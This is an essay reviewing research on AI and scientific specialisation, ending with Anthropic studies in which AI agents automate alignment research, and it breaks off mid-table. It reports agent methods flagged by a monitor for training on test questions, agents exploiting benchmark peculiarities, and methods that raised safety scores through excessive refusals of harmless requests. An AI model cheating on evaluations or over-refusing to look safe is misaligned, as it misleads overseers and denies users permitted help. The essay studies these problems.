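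AI may help less as a person gets closer to the frontier of a field. Textbooks and websites explain settled material in many ways, and a model can draw on all of them. Newer work has fewer explanations, and researchers may disagree about what its terms mean. Meteorologists, for example, use "Spanish plume" both for a stream of air and for the wider weather pattern around it. When Al Kalbani and colleagues asked three AI tools which meaning each article used, the answers matched the experts' for only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the articles. But two of the tools proposed future research close to what the experts had proposed in their own review, so AI may already be able to show a newcomer some of the gaps.

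A better experiment would give a random half of new doctoral students an AI tutor for a field outside their own. After a year or two, specialists could question all the students about what is known in that field and what isn't, with the students answering without AI. The experiment would be hard to run because few students in the other half would agree to avoid AI for that long.

### Believing that one understands

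A clear summary can make a subject seem easier than it is. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in 2024 that AI could give scientists "illusions of understanding". Celik and Al-Hashimi describe how this might happen in *Managing Verification Debt* (2026). Within a dozen prompts, a conversation with AI can turn a tentative question into what looks like a coherent research programme whose central claims nobody has checked. The researcher then mistakes familiarity with the argument for understanding, especially when the material is outside their own field. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) reports that an automatically generated review seemed competent at first, but finding its faults took long and tedious work.

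The learning experiments support this worry less than one might expect. Contractor and Reyes's students rated their own knowledge about equally with and without AI, even though those with AI did better on the test. In the Trio experiment, the AI users correctly reported learning less than the others. Some wrote that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding.

But people in these experiments had just struggled with a task or knew that a test was coming. Someone reading an AI review of a literature usually has neither cue. A reader who is wrongly told that the Spanish plume is moist will not feel confused, and may repeat the error for years. Researchers can partly protect themselves by trying to explain an idea or solve a problem without AI before they rely on it. This would reveal gaps in their memory, but it would not catch errors in the AI's review.

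### When one result is enough

Researchers who consult another field often need only enough of it to use one result, without reaching its frontier. Science has always worked this way, and Jones describes how a valuable new combination becomes an ingredient that other people can use in their own work. Someone who needs Trio for a single experiment loses little by failing a quiz on it. This point is a good reply to much of the evidence from the learning experiments, and it applies to alignment projects that need only working knowledge of a second field. This kind of use also suits AI assistants, which are best at finding a known result, translating it into familiar terms and showing an example.

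However, the researcher must know when the result applies. Suppose someone tests a model for lying with 50 cases, runs ten conversations on each, and uses the bootstrap to compute a confidence interval for the rate of lying. The standard method assumes that the 500 conversations are independent. If the model behaves the same way in all ten conversations on a case, there are only 50 independent pieces of evidence, and the interval should be about three times as wide. An assistant can explain this to anyone who asks whether their conversations are independent. But a researcher who knows only how to run the bootstrap may not know to ask, so they need an assistant that raises the problem unprompted, as a statistician would.

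## Using AI in place of a specialist colleague

Researchers who don't want to learn about confidence intervals can hand the analysis to an AI assistant, as they might once have handed it to a statistician. This works well if the statistician would only have done the calculation, which an assistant can easily do. But a statistician might also have told the team that it needed more cases or was measuring the wrong thing.

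### When tasks open and when they close

In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) describe two opposite effects AI can have on who can do research. AI *opens* a task when it reduces the need for narrow technical skill, so that people with general analytical ability can do what only specialists did before. Their example is data analysis in the social sciences. AI *closes* a task when it is useful only when combined with scarce expertise. Experts' advantage then grows, which raises the skill needed to compete with them and concentrates the work among fewer people. Their example is theoretical physics, where a tool might help only people who can already formulate good hypotheses.

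Both could happen within one alignment project. In the test for lying, AI has probably opened the task of coding the confidence intervals, but it might close the task of deciding what counts as a lie. A philosopher could direct an AI system to write a thousand borderline cases that each test a different part of the definition, while an outsider's instructions might produce a thousand cases with the same flaw. The set of open tasks also changes as AI improves, so the physics example may not hold for long.

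When AI opens one task to more researchers, it can leave another short of people. Agrawal and colleagues measure this with the geometric mean of the number of people on each task, which multiplies the numbers together and takes a root, so a single very small number lowers it sharply. Suppose a field has 100 people and every project needs four tasks. With 25 people on each task, the geometric mean is 25. If AI draws 49 people into each of two tasks and leaves one person on each of the others, it falls to 7, though the field still has 100 people. In materials science, Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to attract researchers to designing new compounds, while the slow work of making them remains thinly staffed.

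They also cite a study of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Specialist laboratories responded to AlphaFold by hiring more biologists to check and interpret its predictions. AI took over part of the specialists' work and increased demand for the rest.

### Three studies of scientific papers

Three large studies have looked for such changes in published papers, and their results seem to contradict each other. *This Time Is Different* (2026) links generative AI to smaller teams and infers that science may be becoming less specialised. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, found that researchers' roles within teams had become narrower. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, found that individual scientists were publishing in more fields.

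| Study | What it compares | Sign of AI use | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *This Time Is Different* | Papers about generative AI tools and papers about its algorithms | AI terms in the title or abstract | 3.05 authors per paper for tools, 4.32 for algorithms |
| Bianchini and Coroama | Papers in one journal before and after ChatGPT | Year of publication | 0.08 fewer tasks per author in 2025 than in 2022 |
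| Zheng and colleagues | The same scientists, mostly biomedical, before and after 2022 | Year of publication, and wording typical of AI | 2.8 fields per author in 2025, up from 2.3 in 2022 |

*This Time Is Different*, a study of 4.8 million papers from 1950 to 2024, compares generative AI papers that name a ready-made tool, such as ChatGPT, with those that name an algorithm, such as self-attention. It counts a paper as generative AI if its title or abstract contains one of 152 terms. Papers that named tools had 29% fewer authors. They were also about half as likely to include a computer scientist, which the study takes as a sign that researchers can now use AI without expert partners.

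This method finds papers that mention AI, which are often not the ones written with its help. A biologist who used ChatGPT to write analysis code would rarely say so in the abstract, so the paper wouldn't count. An essay on whether students cheat with ChatGPT would count even if its author had never used it. Such essays tend to have one or two authors, while a project that trains a new neural network usually needs several, so the difference in team size may come from the kind of work. The study also compares typical team sizes within each of 22 fields and finds that tool papers never have the larger teams. This removes some of the problem, but broad fields such as education and engineering contain many kinds of paper. The study doesn't compare similar teams before and after they started using AI, so it provides little evidence that AI made teams smaller.

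The claim about specialisation has even less support. The study measures concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every field has an equal share of the papers and close to 1 when one field has nearly all of them. It is 0.451 for tools and 0.656 for algorithms, so papers about tools are spread more evenly across fields. But this doesn't show that researchers are less specialised than before, because the coefficient would also be low if every historian used ChatGPT only for history and every chemist only for chemistry.

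**Narrower roles.** The journal PLOS ONE requires papers to report each author's contributions using a standard list of 14 roles. Bianchini and Coroama grouped these into six tasks: ideation, data and coding, execution, writing, coordination, and funding and resources. They tracked how work was divided in 117,211 papers from 2018 to 2025, adjusting for team size, experience and field.

Until 2022, researchers had been taking on more tasks and sharing more of them with their co-authors, but both trends then reversed. By 2025, the share of a team credited with writing had fallen by 2.7 percentage points from its 2022 level, and the share credited with ideation by 2.6 points. For a team of ten, that is about one fewer person credited with ideation in every four papers.

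Their explanation distinguishes how many people can do a task from how many a team needs for it. Suppose a good introduction used to need one author who knew the subject and another who wrote fluent English. With AI, either might be able to write it alone, so more people can do the task and the paper needs fewer of them. AI may also make work easier to hand over. Someone who designed an experiment might once have joined the analysis only to explain one assumption, which an AI assistant can now explain from their notes. Researchers could therefore be able to do more kinds of work but do fewer kinds on each paper.

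Nearly all of the change occurred in new teams, those whose exact combination of authors had not published together before. Established teams showed no clear change. This fits the explanation, since a new team can plan its work around AI, while an established one already has habits and expectations about who does what.

But the effects are small. The unadjusted average was 3.22 tasks per author in 2018–19 and 3.21 in 2024–25, so the decline appears mainly relative to 2022, when the average was higher. Bianchini and Coroama also have no comparison group, because every team gained access to ChatGPT at the same time. The end of pandemic working arrangements or new habits of giving credit might explain part of the change. In computer science, the field closest to most alignment research, participation in ideation and coordination departed from its earlier trend, but neither measure of specialisation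 clearly did.

Zheng and colleagues followed 775,323 scientists and found that 35.5% published in a field new to them in 2025, up from 30.4% in 2022. During the 2010s, the references in these scientists' papers had moved slightly closer to their own recent work, but after 2022 the references moved further from it. Moving away from one's earlier work carries the pivot penalty, and it is too early to say whether AI has reduced it.

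Senior scientists moved furthest, and the distance hardly changed for junior scientists. If AI had simply cut the years of study a new field requires, junior scientists should have benefited at least as much. But they also have more reason to stay in one area until they have a permanent job, so this is weak evidence about whether AI reduced the study needed.

The study also uses each paper's wording to estimate how much of it AI wrote. Researchers whose papers showed many signs of AI writing worked in more fields than similar researchers whose papers showed few. This gap existed before 2023 and widened afterward. People who like to explore may be quicker to adopt new tools, and AI may also help them explore further. The choice of sample may also have exaggerated the general increase, because the study included only people with at least three papers in its 2023–2025 collection. An increase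 remained after adjusting for the number of papers each person published.

Scientists usually publish across more fields when their collaborators come from more fields. This link was weaker for heavy users of AI writing, and it weakened further after 2022, as one would expect if AI were supplying some of the knowledge that collaborators used to bring. Across all scientists, though, the average scientist's collaborators came from 5.2 fields in 2025, more than the 4.4 that the earlier trend predicted.

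### How the findings fit together

These results can all be true because they describe different things. Suppose a statistician helped with the design, analysis and text of two biology papers in 2021. In 2025 the same person does only the analysis for four papers across biology, engineering and psychology. They now publish in three fields instead of one and have one role per paper instead of three. If the co-authors also use AI for the parts they find hard, the teams might be smaller.

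Zheng and colleagues also found that roles narrowed, with the average falling from 4.78 of the 14 standard roles in 2022 to 4.56 in 2025. This finding adds little independent support, since 94% of the papers they used for it came from the same family of journals as PLOS ONE.

None of the studies measures breadth in Jones's sense, which requires reaching a field's frontier. Co-authoring a psychology paper doesn't show that someone knows psychology. The evidence is consistent with AI making it easier for people to join projects in other fields, where they still mostly do what they are best at. That would make it easier to combine specialists, but it wouldn't be evidence that specialisation is reversing.

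### Experiments on work outside one's own field

Trends in papers cannot show whether AI supplied the missing expertise, but *The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, describes an experiment that comes much closer. At the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, 776 commercial and research staff developed ideas for real product problems, either alone or in pairs of one commercial and one research employee. A random half had an assistant based on GPT-4. Experts then rated the proposals.

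| Working arrangement | Quality compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 standard deviations |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 |

On average, the assistant helped at least as much as a human colleague from the other department, and people who already had AI gained little from also having that colleague. Without AI, research staff proposed mostly technical solutions and commercial staff mostly commercial ones, but with AI both groups proposed a balanced mix. This is the best evidence that AI can fill in for an absent specialist.

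But pairs with AI were the most likely to produce proposals in the top tenth. A few exceptional ideas can matter more in research than many decent ones, so the second person might still be worth having. The participants also knew their company and its products, even when the problem fell outside their own department. And the experts rated written proposals, which are easier for a language model to make convincing than a working product.

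*GenAI as an Exoskeleton* (Wiles and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with people working further from their own field, in which general consultants at the Boston Consulting Group attempted data-science problems. In the coding task, those with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than those without it, close to the level of the firm's own data scientists. They gained much less in the tasks that required understanding statistics or making predictions. When they later answered questions without AI, they knew no more data science than the consultants who had worked without ChatGPT.

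AI seems to help people more with a specialist's work when their own expertise is closer to the specialist's. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (2025) reports an experiment at the online trading company IG, in which staff planned and wrote articles that its web analysts normally handle. With AI, marketing and technology specialists planned the articles about as well as the analysts. The marketing specialists also wrote them about as well, but the technology specialists did worse. The marketers already knew what a good article for customers looked like, so they could tell which of the AI's suggestions to keep.

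This resembles the pivot penalty on a small scale. A machine-learning researcher who borrows a statistical method is probably like the marketers, since the two fields share much of their mathematics. The same researcher who asks AI to interpret consumer law may be more like the technology staff. These experiments used models from around 2024, and newer systems have surely shifted the point where AI help stops being enough. Nobody has repeated the comparison with alignment researchers.

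*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) draws on a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, interviews with 53, and data on how they used its coding agent. Many said they had become more "full-stack", meaning they now handled parts of a software project outside their specialty. For example, researchers built their own data visualisations, and engineers who normally worked on servers built user interfaces. The staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. If so, a good part of the benefit came from work that nobody would have recruited a specialist for, and measures of team size would not capture it.

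More than half of the employees surveyed said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, though the share is probably higher with today's models. They preferred to hand over tasks whose results they could easily check, and some worried about losing the skills that checking requires. Several also said they now took questions to Claude first and spoke to colleagues less. The survey relies on employees' opinions of their own company's product, so its examples are more informative than its productivity estimates.

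### Individual success and narrower science

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues concluded that AI increases individual scientists' impact but leads science as a whole to cover less ground. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers used AI. Its labels agreed well with those of experts, scoring 0.875 on a scale where 1 means no missed papers and no false alarms.

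Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.85 times as many citations, and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier. These figures mix the effect of AI with other differences between scientists who adopt it and those who don't. For example, a well-funded laboratory can afford both an AI specialist and more experiments.

The collective results were less encouraging. Research that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and the papers that cited it engaged with each other 22% less. Many people had followed the same leads without building much on each other's work. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that AI may be drawing attention to established problems with plenty of data. They leave open whether this is a loss, since it may be sensible to work where a new tool allows quick progress.

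The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes the result more strongly, as a shrinking of the topics that scientists study overall. A narrower range of topics among papers that use AI doesn't establish this. If those papers were added to the work scientists would have done anyway, science could cover as many topics as before, with more papers concentrated on some of them. The overall range would shrink only if researchers left other topics to work on those.

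The finding also seems to conflict with that of Zheng and colleagues, who report that papers in the major fields became less concentrated on a few topics after 2022. The most likely explanation is that the two studies concern different kinds of AI. Zhao (2026), in *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science*, notes that Hao and colleagues count AI methods going back to early machine learning. Those early methods had to learn from many examples, which limits them to topics with a lot of data, whereas a chatbot can help even when the researcher has no data. Neither study provides much direct evidence about alignment, since Zheng and colleagues' sample is mostly biomedical and the six disciplines that Physics World lists for Hao and colleagues' *Nature* study don't include computer science.

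AlphaFold shows that even a specialised system can widen the range of topics that researchers study. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that once biologists could look up a predicted shape for almost any protein, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on other proteins. Early drug development had not yet shifted similarly. AlphaFold supplied missing information about the proteins that researchers had neglected, whereas a method that needs existing data about each topic would favour topics that are already popular.

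### How ambitious a project to choose

Researchers may also choose different questions because they expect others to apply AI to their answers. Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, places all questions on a line, with similar questions close together. Once someone has answered two questions, people can guess the answers to those in between, but the guesses get worse as the gap widens. AI removes the uncertainty in these guesses if the gap is small enough. For example, if researchers know what a drug does at 10 mg and at 50 mg, AI can work out its effect at 30 mg, but not at 100 mg.

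A scientist decides how far beyond the last known answer to look. Without AI, a step of length *d* is worth *d* − *d*²/6, in units that make the arithmetic simple. The second term is the cost of the uncertain gap that the step leaves behind. If AI can bridge the gap, that cost disappears and the step is worth *d*. When research itself costs almost nothing, the best choices are:

| Widest gap AI can bridge | Best step | Value of the step |
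|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

Scientists ignore weak AI and take the same step as before. With moderate AI, they take a shorter step so that AI can fill the gap, and they become more ambitious only when AI is strong. Gans does not regard the stage with shorter steps as a loss, since the shorter step is worth 2 and the longer one only 1.5. This stage disappears if research is expensive enough.

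In alignment, each question might be whether an AI model would lie in a given situation. If AI could reliably predict a model's behaviour in cases between those already tested, researchers might choose each new case close enough to the last for the prediction to work. They would then have solid knowledge of customer service and similar situations, but would reach very different ones later. However, the theoretical model assumes that AI can only fill gaps between known answers. The best current systems also find answers beyond them, so the theoretical model's predictions apply mainly to how people use weaker tools.

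### When everyone takes the same advice

A team that replaces its statistician with an AI assistant may get the same statistical advice as every other team that does so. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates how this could affect a research community. Each of 100 simulated researchers has a strategy of 20 yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depends on several others. AI can advise on ten of the 20 choices. In each round, a researcher copies a more successful neighbour, asks the AI, or tries changing one choice within their own expertise.

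The simplest version of the AI gives everyone the same advice, to copy those ten choices from whoever is doing best. Copying can hurt a team's results when the choices work only in combination with the leader's other ten. In the lying test, for example, one team's automatic grader might work well because a statute settles every case. A team that studies vaguer kinds of deception could copy the grader and get worse results.

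Uniform advice reduced the diversity of strategies by 25% on average. It improved the final results only when three conditions held together:

- the ten choices that AI advised on were largely independent of the rest
- researchers asked for advice in moderation
- researchers had limited expertise of their own.

Researchers who could explore only 5 of the 20 choices themselves kept a small benefit from shared AI advice. Those who could explore 15 often improved quickly at first but finished behind a community without AI, because they all settled too early on the same fairly good strategy. Shared advice is therefore most useful to people with narrow expertise and can do more harm to a community of broad researchers. Automated alignment researchers built on one model could converge in a similar way.

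Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, the AI recommended the choices of a random researcher from the top tenth, which helped only where the choices were largely independent. In the other, it looked at everything a researcher was doing and suggested the single change that would help them most. This improved results under a much wider range of conditions and, when researchers used it sparingly, kept their strategies as varied as before or slightly more so. A good human colleague can give this kind of advice because they have sat through the meetings and know why the team made its earlier decisions. An AI assistant would need much of this context in writing, and research teams rarely record it.

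The simulation favors AI by assuming that researchers see immediately whether a suggestion would improve their work, so bad advice wastes only one round. Fazelpour and colleagues point out that real researchers often can't tell, especially in the areas where they most want help.

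## AI agents that carry out alignment research themselves

When researchers use AI as a tutor or a stand-in for a colleague, they still choose which experiments to run. In two studies that Anthropic published in 2026, AI agents chose the experiments, ran them, and used the results to decide what to try next. Anthropic makes the models used as the agents, so it has a commercial interest in the agents doing well. It has released the code so that others can test the method.

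### Weak models supervising stronger ones

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them with feedback that is sometimes wrong. Researchers study this problem by using a weak AI model in place of the human and a stronger model in place of the more capable system. In April, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) described agents that searched for training methods that would let the strong model outperform its weak teacher.

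The models had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. The teacher, an open model with 0.5 billion parameters, labelled the training examples and got some of them wrong. The student, which had 4 billion parameters, learned from those labels. Each score measured how much of the accuracy gap a method closed between the teacher and a student trained on correct labels. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a method that gets the student to 75% using the teacher's labels closes three quarters of the gap and scores 0.75.

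Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing findings and code through a forum. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, they had a method that scored 0.97. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

This comparison favors the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in only 112 hours, and these two adjusted existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also have their answers scored as often as they liked, so the 0.97 may partly reflect methods that happened to suit the test questions.

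The methods' results on tasks the agents hadn't worked on are more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plain-language account of the study, the best method scored 0.94 on maths problems and 0.47 on code, still twice the human baseline. A second method scored 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. It relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which are much less reliable for code than for maths.

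Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. The method compares the teacher's labels with the student's preferences to estimate where the teacher is likely to be wrong. On Anthropic's data, Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct the labels, and the gain was half a point, which could easily be chance. The researchers tested only one method and one simple way of eliciting the model's preferences, so another attempt might succeed. But they also think agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data available to them.

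The agents drew on wide knowledge of machine learning. One method, which scored 0.93, used a technique from interpretability to look for a pattern in the student's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones. It used this pattern to decide which labels to trust, then refined the student with an evolutionary search, which tries random changes and moves towards those that help. A human team might have needed a specialist for each part. The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, so even experts had only a rough sense of what was worth trying.

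People gave each agent a different vague direction to start from, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Another team of nine agents, which had no such directions, soon concentrated on a few ideas, such as training the student on its own predictions. That team finished at almost three times the human score, compared with more than four times for the team with directions. Someone writing these directions needs to know the field's main approaches, but only in outline. More detailed guidance made the agents less effective. They did much worse when Claude drew up a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and following a fixed sequence of research steps also worsened their results.

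### Ten alignment failures

The August study addressed faults that models already have. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set agents to reduce ten of them, one at a time:

- sycophancy, or agreeing with a user who is wrong
- deception
- hallucination
- concealing uncertainty
- power seeking
- social bias
- privacy violations
- giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful help out of a model
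- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in a document
- reward hacking, or meeting the letter of a goal but not its purpose.

For each failure, the researchers picked a small open model with plenty of room to improve. The agents then worked in a loop:

1. Four agents survey the literature. One covers general training methods, one covers methods for this failure, one covers its causes and measurement, and one covers recent related work. They write up each method as a short recipe that another agent could follow.
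2. Five research agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and the results on a shared forum. Each chooses a method and describes it in a short paper before seeing how well it works.
3. A monitoring agent reads the code and rejects any method that trains on test questions or copies answers from a stronger model.
4. The research agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
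5. A separate program scores the trained model, and the result goes on the forum. The research agents then choose their next methods, for up to 48 hours or until progress stops.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The agents knew which benchmarks were used but never saw the questions. A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

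The researchers held back some tests to check whether a method had really changed the model's behaviour. One was an extra benchmark that the agents didn't know about. Another was Petri, an automated audit in which an AI model invents a scenario, talks to the trained model and grades its behaviour. The researchers also applied the winning methods to larger models.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. The top method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing did better in almost all of the Petri audits and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are much more convincing than the April study's because the agents could not adapt their methods to the hidden tests. A monitor flagged 2.4% of the 1,601 methods as cheating,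 but none of those were winning methods.

The improvements may have had side effects. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, math or ability to follow instructions. But each check used only 200 to 300 questions, so it would miss any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following got worse under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points under five of them.

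### Thirty ideas from 28 researchers

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each researcher had up to eight hours per idea and followed the same rules as the agents. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The team implemented each idea and used it to train the target model three times.

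The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the graphics processors, while the researchers received $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, and a researcher spending eight hours on one idea costs $1,200.

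However, the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results. A person who learned that an idea had made the model worse at mathematics could often fix the problem within a day, as the agents did. Chen and colleagues therefore don't consider this a direct comparison. Stronger researchers might also have done better.

The agents' score is also inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods each closed 50% of the gap, but measurement error typically moved each score up or down by 5 points, the highest score would be about 63%. The hidden benchmark and the audits largely avoid this problem, but the comparison with people used the ordinary scores.

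For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while ideas from six researchers closed 20% on average. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea. Most of the difference in the averages therefore comes from weaker human ideas, which a research team would have discarded after testing.

The best human idea and the best AI method for deception are also very similar. Both start from the observation that a model may answer a plain question correctly and then contradict itself under pressure, for instance when a user offers a $200 tip for an answer they would prefer. Both train the model to give the same answer with or without pressure. The human idea focuses on questions where the model changes its answer under pressure. The agents' method uses pairs of examples that differ only in whether a statement in the question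 is true, so that the model learns to correct false statements without also contradicting true ones.

### Whose knowledge the agents used

Chen and colleagues found that agents reached similar scores whether they started from an experienced researcher's idea or chose their own direction. They compared 30 runs that started from the 30 human ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose for themselves. The guided agents had to implement the human idea faithfully and then improve on it, but they could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. If a person's broad knowledge were essential for choosing what to try, the guided agents should have done better.

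Giving each agent in a team a different human idea did not help either. The researchers tested this on jailbreaks, with seven teams for each starting condition. Teams given five different ideas at first spread their work over the equivalent of nearly four of the eight known families of methods, compared with nearly three for teams that shared one idea. This advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts. By the second half of the runs, every kind of team was working almost entirely within one family.

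In the April study, by contrast, different starting directions helped a lot. Those directions were vague, so an agent could keep following one while changing its methods, whereas the August agents started from a specific proposal that they could soon replace. The difference in results could also be partly chance, because the April comparison had only one team of each kind.

The agents still depended on human ideas, since every run in the main experiments began with a survey of published research. Chen and colleagues tried removing parts of the system while agents worked on sycophancy:

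| What the agents had | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Survey, internet and shared forum | 23.3% |
| Survey and internet, but no shared forum | 17.1% |
| Survey and shared forum, but no internet | 29.4% |
| Shared forum only | 20.7% |

When the agents had no internet access, removing the survey cut their score from 29.4% to 20.7%. We would expect a drop if the agents needed to know the literature, but each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same system differ by more than these gaps. The full system also scored lower than the one without internet access, which is more likely chance than a sign that web access does harm. Claude also learned a great deal of published research in training, so agents without a survey would still know much of the field.

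The literature strongly shaped what the agents tried. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% taught the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. Copies of one system might be expected to concentrate on the same approaches in this way. But the agents did not follow the literature blindly, and on jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty they switched to a different kind of training once it worked better.

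Crowding did little visible harm to the scores. In two additional runs, the agents could test only methods that an AI judge considered surprising. The winning methods from these runs were more novel than the usual AI methods and the human ideas, which the judges had rated about equally novel. On power seeking, the novel method did much better than the usual one in the Petri audit, but on sycophancy it did worse. Well-known methods may be a good choice for well-known problems, but relying on them would do more harm when the literature hasn't solved the problem.

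People had already turned much of the knowledge from outside machine learning into scored benchmark questions. One test of social bias draws on a study by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, and a privacy test has a section on the European Union's data protection law. The agents could therefore improve a model's score on these tests without learning any economics or law.

The results depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When a team of agents tried to improve results on only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap there. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. A larger experiment with jailbreaks gave a similar result. The successful runs therefore relied on people who knew several ways to measure each failure and had read examples from every benchmark before accepting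 it. Wen and colleagues had already concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

### Larger models and an early version of Claude

Developers need methods that work on the models they release, not only on the small models that are convenient to experiment on. Chen and colleagues therefore ran twelve agents for a week on each of two larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The agents had to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, as measured by Petri.

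Both models improved on all ten. But the agents found their best acceptable method for the larger model 80 hours before the end, and the next 112 attempts produced nothing better. More agents or more time may therefore bring much smaller gains once the obvious methods have been tried.

The highest-scoring methods also made the models refuse too many harmless requests. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the best method scored 48, but the researchers' rules excluded it, and the best acceptable method scored 22. The researchers had added a check for needless refusals because they knew that refusing more requests is the easiest way for a model to look safe. Without that check, the agents would have delivered a less useful model with a higher safety score.

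In the most realistic test, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally provides. The agents could create only training data, not new training methods. In about 60 hours they tried more than 50 solutions. Their best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, using only about 2,400 training examples made from simple templates and public datasets. The released Claude Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

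This suggests that agents could do a useful part of the work on a real product, but not that they could replace nearly all of it. The agents spent 60 hours improving the score on this one audit, and the 65% is the best of their attempts. Anthropic's normal training has to prepare a model for many situations that the audit leaves out. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which could bring the old behaviour back.

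A computer could score the results of all these experiments. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in earlier models for anyone to build one. Others might appear only after an agent has worked for days, so one test would take as long as hundreds of the 30-minute training runs. Agents that need quick feedback would make slower progress on these failures.

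### The case for delegation

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's former Superalignment team and worked on the April study, thinks people should aim to hand alignment research over to AI. In the essay *Alignment is not solved*, Leike writes that people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well, rather than work out how to align a superintelligence directly. If people could eventually solve the problem, such a model could too.

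The argument depends on whether people can make that first model trustworthy. Leike thinks they can, because alignment researchers could still understand the work of a human-level model. Simple changes to training also greatly reduced bad behaviour in Anthropic's models during 2025, as measured by automated audits. If the first model is trustworthy, each new model could take on a little more of the research, and developers could improve their safeguards as they went.

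Many areas of alignment research already have a measure of progress. The gap score from the April study can measure progress on supervising stronger models. Automated audits can measure how well a released model behaves, and automated attacks can measure how well developers control a model that might misbehave. In other areas, researchers could write a detailed marking scheme and revise it when agents find ways to exploit it.

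Leike admits that there has been little progress on hard tasks without a clear measure of success, although Anthropic's team spent much of 2025 on them. One example is research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. But agents could make up for poor taste by trying many ideas, keeping the interesting results and repeating those experiments several times. Leike adds that decisions based on taste take up only a small fraction of alignment researchers' time, so automating the rest of their work would still help them a great deal.

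The two Anthropic studies support the part of this argument about trying many ideas. Agents with no special guidance found good methods by testing about 150. But this worked because each test took about half an hour and produced a score. Taste can also matter a lot even though it takes little time. A researcher might choose a question in an afternoon and spend a year answering it, and the wrong choice would waste the year. Leike's argument also assumes that alignment researchers can judge everything a human-level agent does, which is harder when the work draws on fields they don't know.

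Leike reports that by the end of 2025 Claude wrote almost all of the research code for Anthropic's alignment team and read most of the transcripts of model behaviour. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that AI companies report how much of their research AI performs. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's models, and people still supervised the work. It covers all of the company's AI research, so the share for alignment could be higher or lower.

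### Which work agents could take over first

Africa, an alignment researcher, expects AI to take over some kinds of alignment work much sooner than others. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, names five things that determine how soon: how cheaply someone can check the result, how clearly the task is specified, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many fields the task combines. These lead to four categories:

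| Kind of work | Example | Africa's forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
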